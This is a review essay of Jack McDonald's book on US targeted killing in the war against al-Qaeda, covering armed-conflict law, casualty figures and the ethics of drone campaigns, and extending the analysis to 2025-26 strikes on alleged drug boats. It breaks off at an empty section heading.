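# Jack McDonald's "Enemies Known and Unknown": Targeted Killing in America's Transnational War

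## The book, its author and the war it examines

*Enemies Known and Unknown*, by Jack McDonald, is a study of the war that the United States has fought against al-Qaeda since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its main subject is targeted killing, in which a state uses drones, raids or missiles to kill people it has individually singled out. Hurst published the book in London in April 2017, and Oxford University Press published it in New York the same year. McDonald was then a research associate and teaching fellow in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. In an earlier book, *Ethics, Law and Justifying Targeted Killings*, he examined how the Obama administration defended the practice, and he argued that the killings are defensible only as acts of war.

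The subtitle on the title page of McDonald's book is *Targeted Killings in America's Transnational War*, though some booksellers list it with "Wars". McDonald uses "transnational war" to mean a war between a state and an opponent tied to no state or territory. The singular fits the book better because he has mainly one such war in mind.

McDonald wrote the book during Barack Obama's second term as president. It grew out of a puzzle he describes in the preface, which is that critics and defenders in the "drone debate" drew on the same data. Critics used it to argue that the killings were excessive, useless and illegal, while defenders used it to argue that they were precise, useful and legal. He thinks the data can support either case, depending on how one defines the terms, so he asks who gets to define them ("Who gets to judge?", p. vii).

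In July 2016 the US government announced that 473 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 "non-combatants". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London had counted between 380 and 801 civilian dead over the same period, according to its *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016). The two sides nearly agreed on the minimum total killed, which the White House put at 2,436, so they disagreed mostly about who the dead were. Part of that disagreement is probably factual, since an analyst with a video feed and a reporter interviewing a bereaved family will know different things. But part of it may depend on whom one is prepared to call a civilian, which is the question that interests McDonald.

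McDonald examines how Americans have interpreted the law and proposes no legal standard of his own. He describes the parts of the book that bear on policy as "observations and warnings". On page 38, he writes that it is outside his scope to decide whether the September 11 attacks gave the United States a right to use force in self-defence. This will frustrate readers who want to know whether the strikes were lawful. McDonald explains that he proceeds without settling the question because the government is killing people on its own reading of the law, whether or not anyone else shares it.

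### How the campaign grew

The U.S. Congress passed the legal basis for the war, the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), three days after the September 11 attacks, and President George W. Bush signed it on September 18. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons that he determines carried out or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The grant of power is one sentence long and names no enemy, country or end date. Congress has not amended it.

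American forces overthrew Afghanistan's Taliban government in 2001 because it had sheltered al-Qaeda, but al-Qaeda's core members escaped to Pakistan. From then on, in McDonald's account, the war on al-Qaeda itself was essentially a hunt for the members of a network. The first killing "beyond the battlefield" came in Yemen in November 2002, when missiles from a Predator drone hit a vehicle carrying Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, al-Qaeda's leader there, and five other men. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and stepped them up in the second half of 2008. American special forces and gunships began attacking al-Qaeda and its local allies in Somalia in January 2007, and drone strikes followed there in 2011.

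Most of the growth came under Obama, who wanted to keep up the war on al-Qaeda while getting American troops out of long ground wars. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017) puts the total for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia at 563 strikes during his two terms, against 57 under Bush. Its figures for the Obama years are ranges, because reports of each strike differ:

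| Country | Strikes, 2009–2016 | People reported killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 373 | 2,089–3,406 | 257–634 |
| Yemen | 158–178 | 777–1,075 | 124–161 |
| Somalia | 32–39 | 242–454 | 3–12 |

Some strikes were far worse than average. In Obama's first strike in Yemen, commanders who believed they were attacking al-Qaeda hit a tribe with cluster munitions and killed 55 people, 21 of them children.

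Besides drones, the United States used special forces raids to kill or capture suspects. The number of raids rose from 675 in 2009 to roughly 2,200 in 2011, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings*, although the Pentagon said about nine in ten ended without a shot.

McDonald notes in the preface that strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had slumped by the time he began writing. The decline lasted in Pakistan, where the CIA launched 128 strikes in 2010 and there were three American strikes in 2016. It did not last in Yemen or Somalia. Yemen had 38 strikes in 2016, its second heaviest year since 2002, and American strikes in Somalia that year killed at least 204 people, 150 of them in a single attack on a training camp.

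### What a state may do in an armed conflict

In peacetime, a state's agents may generally kill someone only when nothing less will stop a threat to life. Once an armed conflict exists, the law of armed conflict applies. This body of international law governs whom the parties may attack and how, and it gives them far more freedom to kill.

The law of war limits whom attackers may kill and how. The rule of distinction requires them to tell lawful targets from civilians and to attack only the lawful targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) adds that civilians lose this protection only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states, according to *Proportionality in Attack (Rule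 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012). An attacker may therefore foresee that civilians will die and still act lawfully, provided the number is not excessive. The ICRC also holds that commanders must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. Other rules restrict the manner of killing, and their results can look bizarre. McDonald points out at the start of chapter 4 that a soldier may lawfully try to kill an enemy with a blast that ruptures the internal organs, but generally may not use a laser designed to blind.

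The biggest departure from peacetime rules is status-based targeting, or attacking people because they belong to an enemy force, whatever they are doing at the time. A soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target, whereas a police officer who shot a sleeping suspect would be committing murder. The ICRC notes that medical staff and chaplains are exempt, but cooks and clerks in uniform are not.

In chapter 4, McDonald writes that the United States treats al-Qaeda as a military body in its own right, with no civilian population, so anyone who belongs to it is potentially a target. How the government classifies a group can greatly affect who is targeted, as with al-Shabaab in Somalia. For years, American forces targeted individual al-Shabaab members with links to al-Qaeda, or struck the group to defend allied troops. After the government classed al-Shabaab as an "associated force" of al-Qaeda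 in late 2016, it regarded every member as a legitimate target, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported. The phrase "associated force" does not appear in the 2001 authorisation, and al-Shabaab did not exist when Congress passed it.

All of this presupposes an armed conflict between the United States and al-Qaeda, and international lawyers disagree about whether one exists.

### War as something people construct

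McDonald approaches that question through an idea he sets out in chapter 1, that war, warfare and law are social constructions. They exist because people share beliefs and rules about them, and they change when those beliefs and rules change. He says that a state of war, unlike a rock, cannot be perceived directly. On this view, people use law to judge violence, which is the subject of most writing on drones, but law also helps shape the violence itself, because officials consult it before they act. McDonald's shorthand on page 8 is "No memo: no missile," meaning that a strike does not happen without a government lawyer's opinion that it is lawful.

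McDonald's main illustration compares the killing of al-Harithi with that of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. American pilots shot down Yamamoto's aircraft over the Solomon Islands in April 1943, after codebreakers had read his itinerary. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Bush administration, had argued that if that killing was acceptable, so is targeted killing today. McDonald replies that the two cases have less in common than they seem to. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, thought the plan to kill Yamamoto unusual enough to check with Washington, and by one account the secretary of the navy took advice from churchmen. The killing was a one-off, in a war the United States was winning by defeating fleets and taking islands. Al-Harithi's name, by contrast, was on a CIA list, and killing men like him was how the United States was fighting the war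 McDonald examines. The Americans found him by tracking his mobile phone, military lawyers checked the strike, and a general watched the car on a video feed while authorising it.

This is persuasive as history, but it does less to weaken Yoo's legal point, because if an enemy commander is a lawful target, the frequency of such killings doesn't change that. McDonald would probably not mind, since he wants the comparison to show that a new way of fighting has appeared, and it does.

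A second illustration is less convincing. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, officials discussed having a B-2 bomber drop a 500-pound bomb on his compound in Pakistan. They rejected the idea because they could not be sure it would work and they wanted proof that he was dead. McDonald notes that a B-2 can carry 40,000 pounds of bombs, easily enough to be certain of killing him, and sees the decision not to use them as a sign of how far law and American values restrain the use of force. He may be right, but the officials' wish for proof of death was also a reason, and it had nothing to do with law.

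The serious challenge to this way of thinking comes from legal scholars who doubt that international law restrains states at all. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that states do what suits them and then find a legal justification for it. The torture of prisoners in the early years of the war seems to support them, since Department of Justice lawyers had declared the methods legal. McDonald responds that the episode is evidence of how central law was, because the government went to great lengths to obtain legal approval before it acted. The methods counted as lawful until Goldsmith, then a department official, withdrew the opinion in December 2003. A sceptic can answer that a government able to get torture approved can get anything approved, and it is hard to say on this evidence alone that the sceptic is wrong. McDonald does establish the narrower point that legal categories, even bad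 ones, settled which options officials thought they had.

The change of president fits that narrower claim. Obama rejected torture and promised to fight within the rule of law, but he continued the war and greatly increased the targeted killings. McDonald sees the promise and the increase as connected, because a government that still means to destroy al-Qaeda but has ruled out the "dirty" methods will rely on the method its lawyers regard as clean.

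### The Yugoslav precedents

McDonald opens the introduction with the wars that broke up Yugoslavia in the 1990s, where he finds most of the elements of the later war on al-Qaeda.

The Predator drone made its first operational flights over Bosnia in 1995. It was unarmed and sent back live video that intelligence analysts, who were used to still photographs, could not properly process. The US military first tried using drones to guide other aircraft's weapons with a laser during the Kosovo war of 1999, and it did not test-fire a missile from a Predator until February 2001. McDonald thinks the missile was in some ways less important than the near-instant passing of information from the aircraft to people far away.

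The CIA and American special forces also hunted for people indicted by the tribunal that the United Nations Security Council had set up in The Hague to try war crimes committed in Yugoslavia. Contractors working for the CIA abducted Stevan Todorović, a Bosnian Serb police chief responsible for the torture and persecution of civilians, and handed him to NATO troops. The law on such operations was unclear. McDonald doubts that many people were bothered at the time, though a great many were a few years later, when the CIA was seizing al-Qaeda suspects in much the same way.

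The wars in Yugoslavia also raised questions about sovereignty. Warlords, paramilitaries and criminal gangs with no standing as states did much of the fighting, and foreign governments struggled to decide how to treat them. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authority. So people were already arguing about who may use force, and what sort of group can be a party to a war, well before September 11.

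McDonald describes the links between these events and what came later as "accident, coincidence and irony", and does not claim that one caused the other. His caution is justified, because the people the Americans hunted in Yugoslavia were wanted for trial. The United States had to decide that it was at war before it moved from hunting such suspects to listing people to kill.

The first half of the book is about that decision. It covers how a war with a network can exist in law, how American politicians and lawyers created this one, and what idea of justice could support it. The second half is about the killing itself, from picking individuals out of the societies they live in to the effects on civilians and on the allies who joined the later war against Islamic State.

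## Whether a state can be at war with a network

American presidents since 2001 have said the country is at war with al-Qaeda, while their lawyers say it is in an "armed conflict". McDonald spends much of chapter 2 on the difference between the two terms, which matters because a network cannot take part in a war as international lawyers define it but may be able to take part in an armed conflict.

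### War and armed conflict

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined war as "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will", which does not limit war to states. Lassa Oppenheim, whose textbook shaped international law in the early twentieth century, defined it more narrowly as a contention between two or more states, in which each uses its armed forces to overpower the other and dictate the peace. On that definition, a war with al-Qaeda is impossible. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took the same view shortly after the September 11 attacks, when he called Bush's use of "war" a misnomer.

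Lawyers adopted the term "armed conflict" partly to close a loophole. War used to be a legal condition that governments created by declaring it, so a government could avoid the rules by fighting without a declaration. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 removed that option, because they apply to any armed conflict between states, even when one side denies that a state of war exists. All four also share an article, known as Common Article 3, that sets minimum standards for conflicts "not of an international character". Its drafters were thinking of civil wars and rebellions, but the US government places its fight with al-Qaeda in the same category, non-international armed conflict.

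The president talks of war to explain a long fight to the public. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch, then translates the president's language into the legal terms of armed conflict. The historian Michael Howard criticized the political use of the word. He thought it a "terrible and irrevocable error" to declare war on terrorists because it gave them a dignity that they wanted and did not deserve.

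An armed conflict requires actual violence, so a government cannot create one by declaring it. Almost any use of force between states is enough, but the threshold is higher within a state, because otherwise every serious riot would qualify. McDonald gives the example of the 2011 riots in Britain, which the police struggled to control but which did not amount to an armed conflict.

The usual test for whether an internal armed conflict exists comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the Yugoslav tribunal tried for crimes against civilians. In 1995 the appeals judges rejected his challenge to the tribunal's jurisdiction and held that such a conflict requires "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. Lawyers take this to mean that the violence must be intense enough, and the group organised enough to count as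 a party. The judges added that in an internal conflict the laws of war apply throughout the territory that a party controls. This works for a rebel army that holds a province, but it is much harder to apply to a few dozen people moving between safe houses in several countries.

The US Supreme Court considered the legal status of the conflict with al-Qaeda in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). The Bush administration wanted to try Salim Hamdan, a Guantánamo Bay prisoner who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, before a special military commission. It argued that the Geneva Conventions did not protect him because al-Qaeda was not a state and so could not be a party to them, and because the conflict was too international for Common Article 3, which covers conflicts "not of an international character". The Court ruled against the commission by five votes to three. It held that Common Article 3 did apply,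 because the phrase means a conflict that is not between nations.

McDonald writes in chapter 3 that the Supreme Court has held that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict with al-Qaeda. That seems a generous reading of *Hamdan*. The justices were deciding what protection the government owed to a man captured in Afghanistan. They did not apply the Tadić test to the violence or ask whether the conflict extended to Yemen or Pakistan. Still, a ruling that protected prisoners also, oddly, gave the government a respectable authority for saying that the conflict was real.

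### A conflict that follows the enemy

To show why the classification matters, McDonald compares the killing of al-Harithi in Yemen in 2002 with that of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose safe house an American F-16 bombed in 2006. Neither man was a soldier of any state or died on a front line, but Zarqawi's death caused far less argument because there was a recognised armed conflict in Iraq and none in Yemen. The strike on al-Harithi was an act of war only if the American conflict with al-Qaeda extended to wherever he was.

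The core of the American claim is that the conflict follows the enemy, so American forces may use wartime rules wherever they find a member of al-Qaeda. General James Cartwright, whom McDonald quotes at the head of chapter 3, said of countries that had not attacked the United States that "we are looking for a person, not a country". On September 17, 2001, the day before he signed the congressional authorisation, Bush signed a secret order authorising the CIA to capture or kill al-Qaeda's leaders, according to the online magazine Jadaliyya.

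It can be hard to tell which conflict a strike belongs to. McDonald calls this the "many conflicts problem", and his example is Baitullah Mehsud, who founded the Pakistani Taliban in 2007. A CIA drone fatally wounded Mehsud in August 2009. He had been in touch with al-Qaeda but did not belong to it, and his main enemy was the Pakistani government. The Americans might have killed him as part of the war on al-Qaeda, in support of their troops in Afghanistan, or as a favour to Pakistan. They might also have claimed self-defence, which does not depend on an armed conflict. The US government did not say, and McDonald concludes that outsiders cannot work out the legal basis from what they can observe.

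The critics' case against a borderless conflict is strong. Al-Qaeda may be too loose to count as an organised party, since some of its affiliates share little with it beyond an ideology. Its attacks are also infrequent, and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia the violence between al-Qaeda and the United States has been too sporadic and too slight to qualify as armed conflict. Outside those countries, she thinks states should treat terrorism as a crime and arrest the people responsible. Philip Alston, a former United Nations special rapporteur, says that the existence of a conflict must depend on "the facts on the ground", because a state that can extend the law of war just by announcing it can also remove the rules that stop it from killing arbitrarily.

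Officials in the Obama administration replied that arrest was often impossible. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that al-Qaeda's members sought remote places where neither the United States nor its partners could capture them. The administration could also point to its published policy, which allowed lethal force outside areas of active hostilities only against someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and only where the local government could not or would not deal with the threat.

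McDonald largely sides with the officials on the practical point. He says that O'Connell offers no compelling evidence that police methods would work in regions the state barely governs, and that extending the state's authority there can be worse for the inhabitants than drones. When Pakistan's army went into South Waziristan in 2009, the fighting drove hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the alternative to a drone strike is an ordinary arrest, though it doesn't answer O'Connell's legal argument. The difficulty of arresting someone may be a reason to use force in self-defence, but it has no bearing on whether the violence is intense enough to be an armed conflict.

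### Who gets to judge

McDonald's deeper reply is that the critics want a test that cannot exist. He argues that armed conflict is something people construct, so the lawyers' search for objective criteria rests on a "pretence of objectivity" that is "an illusion, at best" (page 75). He also asks who could overrule the United States, which has a veto in the United Nations Security Council and accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice only case by case. When Nicaragua sued in 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours, the United States denied that the court had jurisdiction and ignored the 1986 judgment against it.

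McDonald points out that states facing a rebellion have long tended to deny that there is an armed conflict, because admitting one would give the rebels a status and oblige the state to follow the rules of armed conflict. The United States instead asserts a conflict that others deny.

In McDonald's account, the behaviour of the whole American government brings the conflict into being. Congress authorised force, the Supreme Court accepted that there was a conflict, and the executive branch organised itself to fight one. He illustrates this with the case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen born in New Mexico whom the United States killed in Yemen in 2011. Obama had decided in February 2010 that al-Awlaki was a lawful target because he ran foreign operations for al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. In the first sentence of its paper on his status, the Justice Department asserted that the country was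 in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Al-Awlaki's father sued to prevent the killing and later sued for damages, but the courts dismissed both suits.

Americans who join an enemy army have never been safe from attack. In the Second World War, Allied forces captured Gaetano Territo, a US citizen serving with the Italian army, and they could easily have killed him without learning his nationality. Al-Awlaki's case differed because senior officials knew who he was and debated beforehand whether they could kill him, and because people disputed whether there was a war at all, which no one did in 1943.

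In *Cross-Border Targeted Killings*, the law professor Rosa Brooks (2015) describes the drone campaign as a "third war" alongside Afghanistan and Iraq. She calls it secret because the government did not officially acknowledge what was widely known. This secrecy is awkward for a theory in which a war exists because people share a belief in it. The memorandum authorising al-Awlaki's killing was secret while he was alive, so the people who shared the relevant belief were mostly officials with security clearances.

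McDonald is right that no one can force the United States to change its mind, but there can still be a right answer without a judge to enforce it. Bankruptcy is also a social construction, yet an accountant can say that a firm is bankrupt when its owner insists otherwise. A committee of the International Law Association, which McDonald quotes, called armed conflict "a socially constructed concept" and also held that its existence depends on objective criteria. McDonald concedes something similar on page 68, where he says that he is describing an institutional belief of the US government, not an objective truth. On that reading, his account explains how Washington came to fight this war, and O'Connell and Alston can still say that Washington is mistaken.

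### A lawful war of attrition

In Chapter 4, McDonald takes the government at its word and asks whether it may lawfully try to destroy al-Qaeda altogether. Governments with such aims have often abandoned the rules. In the "dirty wars" of the 1970s, Latin American military regimes tortured and murdered civilians whom they classed as subversives. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who became a leading legal thinker of the Third Reich, thought total hostility led to such conduct. He argued that attempts to contain the fighting with rules are only a game once each side regards the other as an absolute enemy.

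American officials talked like absolute enemies of al-Qaeda. Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, promised to leave its members with flies walking across their eyeballs. Yet McDonald thinks Schmitt's prediction failed, because the United States did not set out to kill civilians as such and kept many rules, though it broke some important ones. Because the government treats al-Qaeda as having no civilian population, it could aim to annihilate the organisation without aiming to annihilate a people. The law of armed conflict does not limit the number of enemy fighters a state may kill, provided that the attacks are necessary and proportionate.

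Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's senior lawyer, said the war would be over when the United States had killed or captured so many of al-Qaeda's leaders and operatives that the group could no longer attempt a strategic attack on the country. This is an end point of a sort, but it has no date, and the government decides when the war has reached it.

McDonald treats the effectiveness of targeted killing as partly a legal question. He says on page 104 that pointless killing in war fails the requirement of military necessity, so targeted killings that served no purpose would be illegal. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin gives some reason to doubt that they work. She studied how 457 terrorist groups ended and concluded that killing al-Qaeda's leaders was not a promising way to end it. She later described the drone campaign as "remote-control repression".

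McDonald answers that Cronin considers only two options, killing a group's leaders or crushing it with indiscriminate force, and overlooks attrition. Daniel Byman's study of Israeli counterterrorism explains how attrition works. Bomb makers, forgers, trainers and recruiters are scarce and take months or years to replace, so a group that keeps losing them may have plenty of volunteers and still be unable to do much. Attrition fits the American campaign better than killing leaders does, because the strikes also targeted people well below al-Qaeda's top leaders.

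But McDonald admits that it is an open question whether attrition will succeed. He quotes Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's security service, on the frustration of winning every battle but losing the war. This is a problem for his argument about necessity, because by his own reasoning, if no one knows whether the strategy works, no one knows whether it is lawful. He could avoid the problem by asking only whether each attack weakens the enemy, but that test would permit a campaign that never ends.

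Law affects the choice of weapon as well as the choice of goal. Under "No memo: no missile", the lack of a memo prevents a strike, but a memo permits one. McDonald's other example, the decision not to use a B-2 bomber in the bin Laden raid, is about restraint. In chapter 4 he adds that limits on detention gave the Obama administration another reason to rely on targeted killing. Lawful intelligence gathering could replace some of the information that interrogators had tried to get by torture, but the administration had no comparable substitute for holding prisoners, which years of litigation over Guantánamo had made legally difficult.

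Hurst, the publisher, makes a bolder claim in its description of McDonald's book, saying that Obama's respect for the rule of law produced a "status quo of violence" that is, in certain respects, more disturbing than what happened under Bush. Chapters 2 to 5 support the idea that legality helped to sustain the violence, but they do not really support the comparison with Bush. McDonald says plainly that the Bush administration broke international law when it authorised torture, and he attributes the view that Obama was "worse than Bush" to other people. He comes closest to the publisher's claim on page 135, where he remarks that liberal morality permits more violence than most liberals would care to admit.

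There is still a case for the publisher's wording. The legal cover for torture depended heavily on a few opinions, and a single official could withdraw one. A killing programme that Congress has authorised and lawyers routinely review is not vulnerable in this way. Readers will probably find this more disturbing than torture if permanence troubles them more than cruelty does.

### What a state owes to foreigners

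The lawfulness of the war does not settle whether it is just, and chapter 5 asks what sort of liberal could defend it. McDonald contrasts cosmopolitans with pluralists. Cosmopolitans hold that individuals are what matter morally, wherever they live and whatever group they belong to. Pluralists, who start from societies, think a state has special obligations to its own members and accept that other societies will live by different values.

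McDonald argues that the war is incompatible with cosmopolitanism, and he deliberately tests it against an undemanding version from the philosopher Cécile Fabre. Fabre holds that people must not take part in organised practices that seriously harm distant strangers, though they need not spend their lives helping them. War is an organised practice, and most people in the regions where American drones operate have nothing to do with al-Qaeda. McDonald concludes that if the war is wrong even under this modest theory, it is also wrong under stronger ones. Pluralists can be more permissive. John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples*, allows a liberal society to defend itself against dangerous outsiders, and on that basis McDonald thinks the United States may fight al-Qaeda for as long as the group remains a threat.

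McDonald's contrast between cosmopolitans and pluralists is useful but too sharp. He says that the harm to foreigners would "vastly outweigh" the harm that the strikes prevent, but he doesn't estimate how many attacks they prevent, which a cosmopolitan would need to know. Rawls also offers Washington less support than he first appears to. McDonald quotes his demand that liberal peoples respect the human rights of enemy soldiers and civilians as far as possible. So a pluralist can believe that an American president should put Americans first and still think that a Yemeni villager has rights the president must respect.

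The difference between the United States and Europe is clearest in human rights law. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which recognises a right to life, but it maintains that the treaty does not bind it abroad. It also holds that the law of armed conflict displaces human rights law in the conduct of a war. The European Court of Human Rights, to which European governments are answerable, disagrees. In *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011), it found that Britain had violated its obligations by failing to investigate the deaths of five civilians in Basra, in occupied Iraq.

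The disagreement has practical consequences when a strike goes wrong. In 2013 an American strike hit a wedding convoy near Radda in Yemen and killed at least 12 people, most of them probably civilians. Ben Emmerson, a UN special rapporteur, identified 30 American strikes that had killed or injured civilians and argued that the states involved had a duty to explain them publicly. A government that accepts human rights obligations abroad would find it hard to refuse such an explanation, but one that rejects them can treat it as voluntary.

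Obama moved some way towards the cosmopolitans. The Council on Foreign Relations records that in May 2013 he said he would extend to foreigners the "high threshold" for targeting American citizens, a policy that in his words "respects the inherent dignity of every human life". But a later president could drop this policy, and it conceded no legal duty. McDonald expects the gap to become a problem for American diplomacy. As cosmopolitan ideas of human rights gain ground in other Western countries, he writes on page 136, American values will "drive a wedge" between the United States and its natural allies.

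### The conflict with the drug cartels

Some critics of the "war on terror" used to say it made no more sense than a "war on drugs". In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. The following month the Trump administration told Congress that the country was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels, the legal category that earlier administrations had used for the conflict with al-Qaeda.

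By September 2026 the US military had reportedly attacked 68 vessels and killed at least 223 people, according to *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea* by the UN special rapporteur Ben Saul (2026). Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes the 73rd disclosed strike, on November 30, and gives the Associated Press's count of at least 246 dead. The military called the six people it killed that day "narco-terrorists" but did not give their names or nationalities.

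The Tadić test is difficult for the government to meet here. Some cartels may well be organised enough, but intensity is harder to show, since the violence at sea consists largely of American attacks on boats. Defenders of the war on al-Qaeda have argued, as McDonald mentions on page 60, that all the fighting in an area should count, not just the enemy's share. Applied to the boats, this argument is circular, because the strikes would create the conflict that is supposed to permit them. Saul calls the attacks "serial extrajudicial killings" and rejects the government's appeals to both self-defence and the law of armed conflict.

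The American state is also less united over the cartels than it was over al-Qaeda. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had endorsed an armed conflict with the cartels when the strikes began. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) describes the campaign as an unlawful expansion of military force into police work. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues that a united Congress could end the killings through the annual defence authorisation act. Opponents have begun legal action, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*.

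On the view that a state constructs its wars, these gaps give the cartel conflict a weaker claim to be a war than the one with al-Qaeda, but it may still be real, since the military is already acting as though it exists. On the critics' view, even a vote in Congress would not make it a war, because the necessary violence would still be missing. Alston had warned, in a passage McDonald quotes on page 144, that stretching non-international armed conflict to cover drug cartels and criminal gangs would do "deep damage" to both the law of war and human rights law.

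## How known and unknown people become targets

The second half of McDonald's book is about how the United States chooses whom to kill. His account depends on his claim in chapter 1 that American targeted killing is a new form of warfare. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps disagree in *Drone Warfare*, writing that such killings "have always been in the repertoire of military planners" and have simply never cost so little. John Yoo also assumes that the practice is old when he argues from the killing of Admiral Yamamoto.

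Who is right depends partly on the definition. Laurie Blank (2023), in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing*, describes targeted killing as the deliberate use of lethal force, in peacetime or in war, against designated individuals who are known or believed to threaten national security. Yamamoto's death fits that description, and so do many older killings. McDonald concedes that Kaag and Kreps are right at an extreme level of abstraction, but he means something narrower, which he describes on page 16 as large-scale killing by remote platforms, tied to the war on al-Qaeda. He is not strict about the remote platforms, since he also counts special forces raids and says on page 141 that a state could run such a campaign with knives and guns. He thinks it is new for a state to pick out individuals as its ordinary way of fighting a war.

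### Yamamoto and al-Harithi

McDonald contrasts Yamamoto's death, a one-off, with al-Harithi's, which was part of the main effort against al-Qaeda. Yamamoto was so punctual that the historian David Kahn called his intercepted itinerary a death warrant. President Roosevelt approved the attack, and Admiral Nimitz's main military worry was that Japan might replace Yamamoto with a better officer.

The Americans linked al-Harithi to the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*. Micah Zenko reports in *Who Can't America Kill?* that al-Harithi was on an initial list of about two dozen al-Qaeda leaders whom the CIA could kill without asking the president again. The Americans used his phone to identify the vehicle he was in.

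This contrast shows that the United States fights al-Qaeda differently from how it fought Japan. It is weaker evidence that the method is new, because Yamamoto's killing was so exceptional that almost any routine practice would look new in comparison. The Phoenix Program in Vietnam, which McDonald discusses in chapter 6, is a harder test of whether the method is new. The CIA used card files to help South Vietnam's security forces identify the Viet Cong's civilian supporters, many of whom those forces tortured or murdered. The program systematically tried to dismantle a hidden network person by person, about thirty years before al-Harithi's death.

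Phoenix analysts had to fetch and compare records by hand, while their successors could search enormous databases in moments. Phoenix also relied on a local government that could arrest and question people. The United States can now find and kill someone in a place where it has no such partner. These differences are of degree, but they are large enough to make a different sort of war possible.

The claim that this sort of war is distinctively American holds up less well today. McDonald wrote that Israel used similar methods on a smaller scale. Israel has since set out to kill the people who took part in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and its defence minister said the attack's leaders are "all marked for death, everywhere", according to Just Security. France has also fought terrorist groups in armed conflicts built around anticipating threats, as Mignot-Mahdavi (2023) points out in *Rethinking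 direct participation in hostilities*.

### Finding a network inside a society

Members of a clandestine group wear no uniforms and live among people who have nothing to do with it. Some governments have responded by attacking everyone who might be involved. McDonald quotes the Argentinian general Luciano Menéndez, who expected to kill 50,000 people, including 20,000 sympathisers and 5,000 killed by mistake. A government that means to obey the law of armed conflict needs to distinguish the group from the society around it, a process McDonald calls individuation.

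McDonald's model is the campaign against al-Qaeda in Iraq by the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which controls the American military's most secretive units. Armies usually plan attacks on a cycle of one to three days. General Stanley McChrystal, who ran the campaign, thought this was too slow against people who kept moving. The usual steps were to find a target, fix his exact location and "finish" him by killing or capturing him. McChrystal emphasised two further steps, which were to exploit whatever his forces had seized and analyse it for new targets.

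JSOC could send the number of a phone found in a raid to the National Security Agency, which had records of every mobile call in Iraq since the networks restarted after the invasion. The records showed whom the owner had called, and some of those people might become targets of further raids. McDonald compares this to snowball sampling, in which social scientists ask each person they interview to suggest others.

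The method could easily fail. Zarqawi once escaped a strike by getting out of a car while the drone crew had lost sight of it. The method also works better with raids than with missiles, because soldiers can recover phones from the people they target. This makes Iraq a weaker guide to targeting in Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States had few troops or informants and depended heavily on intercepted communications. McDonald acknowledges that the CIA may not have followed JSOC's procedures, but he argues that the core task was the same.

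McDonald regards the computer database as one of the most important technologies behind targeted killing, though few people would think of it as one. In 1970 Edgar Codd, an engineer at IBM, proposed storing data in tables that people could search without knowing how the system arranged it. Businesses used such databases to learn about their customers. By 2012 the marketing company Acxiom held about 1,500 pieces of information on each of some 500 million people. Intelligence agencies could likewise exploit the records people left everywhere, including in places where the agencies could not send a spy.

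### Why drones suit this kind of war

McDonald thinks drones matter chiefly because they suit what he calls "bureaucratic warfare", the product of a legalistic society (page 9). A drone can watch a place for hours and send its video to analysts, commanders and lawyers. In Vietnam, soldiers and their immediate officers had to decide on the ground whom to shoot, but drones let officials far away make much of that decision beforehand, sometimes after months of watching.

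The Obama administration kept a "disposition matrix", a list of suspects with the options for capturing or killing each one. Officials took a median of 35.5 days to approve a target, and senior officials argued over names with lawyers at meetings that became known as "terror Tuesdays". The lawyers had power over who could be attacked. Jeh Johnson, a Pentagon lawyer, angered the military by limiting attacks on al-Shabaab to senior figures who also belonged to al-Qaeda.

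The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou objects that killing people who have no chance of fighting back is hunting, not war. McDonald replies that the rules of war regulate killing and have never required a fair fight. At Cannae, Hannibal surrounded a larger Roman army and slaughtered it while losing few of his own men, and generals have admired him for it ever since. This answers the legal question, but Chamayou could reply that the Romans were at least armed and present.

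An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that a bureaucratic routine for nominating and approving targets leads officials to assume that each death is progress, so they stop asking whether the killings serve any policy. McDonald's account gives some support to this worry, because the lawyers he describes mainly check whether the government may legally kill a person, and a strike can easily pass that test without doing any good.

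### Identity and identification

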